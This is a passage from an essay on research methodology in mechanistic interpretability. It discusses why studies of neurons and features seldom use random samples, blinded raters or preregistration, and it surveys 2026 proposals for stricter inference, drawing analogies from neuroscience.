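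The amount of work involved can't explain the whole pattern, though. Drawing units at random takes a line of code, as does shuffling them before someone rates them, and preregistering a test of one label might take an afternoon. If hours of work were the main obstacle, measured agreement would be rare, as it is in the table, but preregistration would be fairly common.

Small teams are another plausible reason. Liu and colleagues used two of their own authors as raters, so they didn't have to recruit or pay anyone else. For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), one author proposed the research question and ran the human evaluation, and another helped annotate its data. It's harder to blind someone who built the system, and a team of three has few people to spare. A small team makes these safeguards less convenient but doesn't prevent them. Elhage and colleagues blinded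 three of their own authors, and Liu and colleagues measured agreement with only two raters.

Perhaps reviewers don't ask for these safeguards. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gain little prestige from checking other people's results, and that written guidelines would help reviewers who don't know the field. They point to two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn a kind of algebra. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the two accounts impossible to compare.

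The case shows that peer review can miss a conflict. It is not evidence about what reviewers of neuron and feature papers request. Many AI conferences publish their reviews, so someone could search them for requests for random samples or blinded raters. Some evidence also counts against this explanation. The SoLU paper and *Towards Monosemanticity* both include blinded ratings. Anthropic published both papers in its own online series and didn't need to satisfy a conference's reviewers, so the researchers evidently had their own reasons for including the ratings.

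The table better supports the spread of automatic scores as an explanation. OpenAI, Templeton and colleagues, and *C²R* all used language models to test labels, which explains how held-out prediction can be fairly common while measured agreement between people is rare. A researcher who can score thousands of features overnight has less reason to pay three people to judge 30. This is in many ways an improvement, because an automatic test can cover far more inputs.

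An automatic score needs checking before it can replace human judges. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in such scores. The experts in *Explanations that Transfer* judged only units that already had high scores. Their success suggests that high scores are usually deserved, but it can't show whether the other units deserved to be rejected.

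Finally, some researchers doubt that human judgement is the right target. Lan and colleagues list subjective human scoring as a warning sign when it is the main evidence for a claim, because they consider people inconsistent and too slow for large studies. They prefer preregistered automated tests. They also warn against relying too much on automatic labels, citing Heap and colleagues' work on networks with random weights. To address both problems, they propose intervening on the network and comparing it with null models.

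If this doubt is justified, it weakens the case for blinding raters and measuring agreement, but not the case for random choice, which matters just as much for causal tests.

None of these explanations is based on a direct test, such as a survey asking authors why they left a safeguard out. Even the case for automatic scores is based only on a pattern in fifteen papers.

### The case for exploration

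Many researchers would answer that the field is young and that strict rules would get in the way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, suggest that the study of networks' internal mechanisms aims to be the biology of deep learning, while a mathematical theory of training should be its physics. The comparison with biology supports exploratory work, since naturalists described many species before anyone could explain them and did not have to choose their specimens at random.

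Lan and colleagues accept much of this. They think a new field benefits from starting "free-form and flexible", and they don't want fixed rules yet. But they believe researchers now have enough experience to begin drafting guidelines and revising them in public. They answer the objection that methods change too quickly by arguing that programming tools also change constantly, while good programming practice has lasted.

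One of their precedents seems especially useful here. In 2001, biologists agreed on the minimum details to publish about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A similar standard for research on single units would leave researchers free to explore, as long as they reported how many units they had examined.

A more serious objection is that a strict protocol can precisely measure the wrong thing. The SoLU study used randomly chosen neurons and blinded raters, but its authors later lost confidence in their measure, a problem that more raters would not have fixed.

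Lan and colleagues give an invented medical example in which researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that flag urgent heart symptoms. Auditors check the code, prompts and baselines and reproduce the main plots. They then notice that the researchers measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the model's scores for "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several of the supposedly important parts have no effect or the opposite effect, so the central claim fails even though the earlier checks were sound.

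This is a good argument for exploring before fixing a protocol, since people often discover that a measure is wrong by looking at examples. But the SoLU paper found the flaw in its measure partly because it had a clear result to question, so this is only a weak argument against safeguards.

### The 2026 calls for stricter inference

Several papers from 2026 call for researchers to justify their conclusions more carefully, but their requirements differ. Lee and colleagues set a different standard for each use. Repairing a faulty model requires falsifiable claims about the cause of the fault, detecting hidden faults requires findings that others can reproduce, and anticipating new faults requires predictions. On this view, a researcher who only wants ideas for the next experiment can work less rigorously than one who wants to certify a model. Lin and Liu similarly apply their rules only to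 papers that use causal language, so an author can avoid them by only describing what a unit responds to.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out six principles for moving from an observation to a claim about a mechanism. The table applies them to the months neuron.

| Principle | What it would mean for the months neuron |
|---|---|
| Findings depend on how researchers measure. | Check whether the label survives a different dataset and a different threshold for firing. |
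| The choice of what to study is itself a hypothesis. | Test whether a single neuron is the right unit, or whether a combination of neurons does better. |
| Information can be present without being used. | Change the neuron's activation and see whether predictions about months change. |
| Having an effect differs from having a known role. | Say what the neuron does with months, and predict which outputs should change and which should not. |
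| Knowing the roles of the parts differs from knowing how they work together. | Find out which other units supply the neuron and which depend on it. |
| A good explanation should survive changes of conditions. | Look for the same arrangement in a model trained from a different random start. |

These principles come partly from neuroscience, which went through a similar period. Researchers found neurons that responded to faces and at first thought these explained how the brain represents objects. Later work showed that much of the information lies in the joint activity of many cells. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still decode which task an animal was doing after excluding the selective neurons. Donnelly and Roegiest got a similar result when they removed the sentiment neuron.

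Experiments in neuroscience show that interventions can also mislead. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates what the region itself contributes. Ablating a unit in a neural network can instead understate its contribution, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss.

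However, Hu and colleagues don't ask for blinded raters, preregistration or measured agreement. A researcher could follow all six principles on one neuron picked because its examples looked tidy. Lan and colleagues come closer by recommending preregistered tests, evaluating on random or complete slices of the data, and publishing negative cases.
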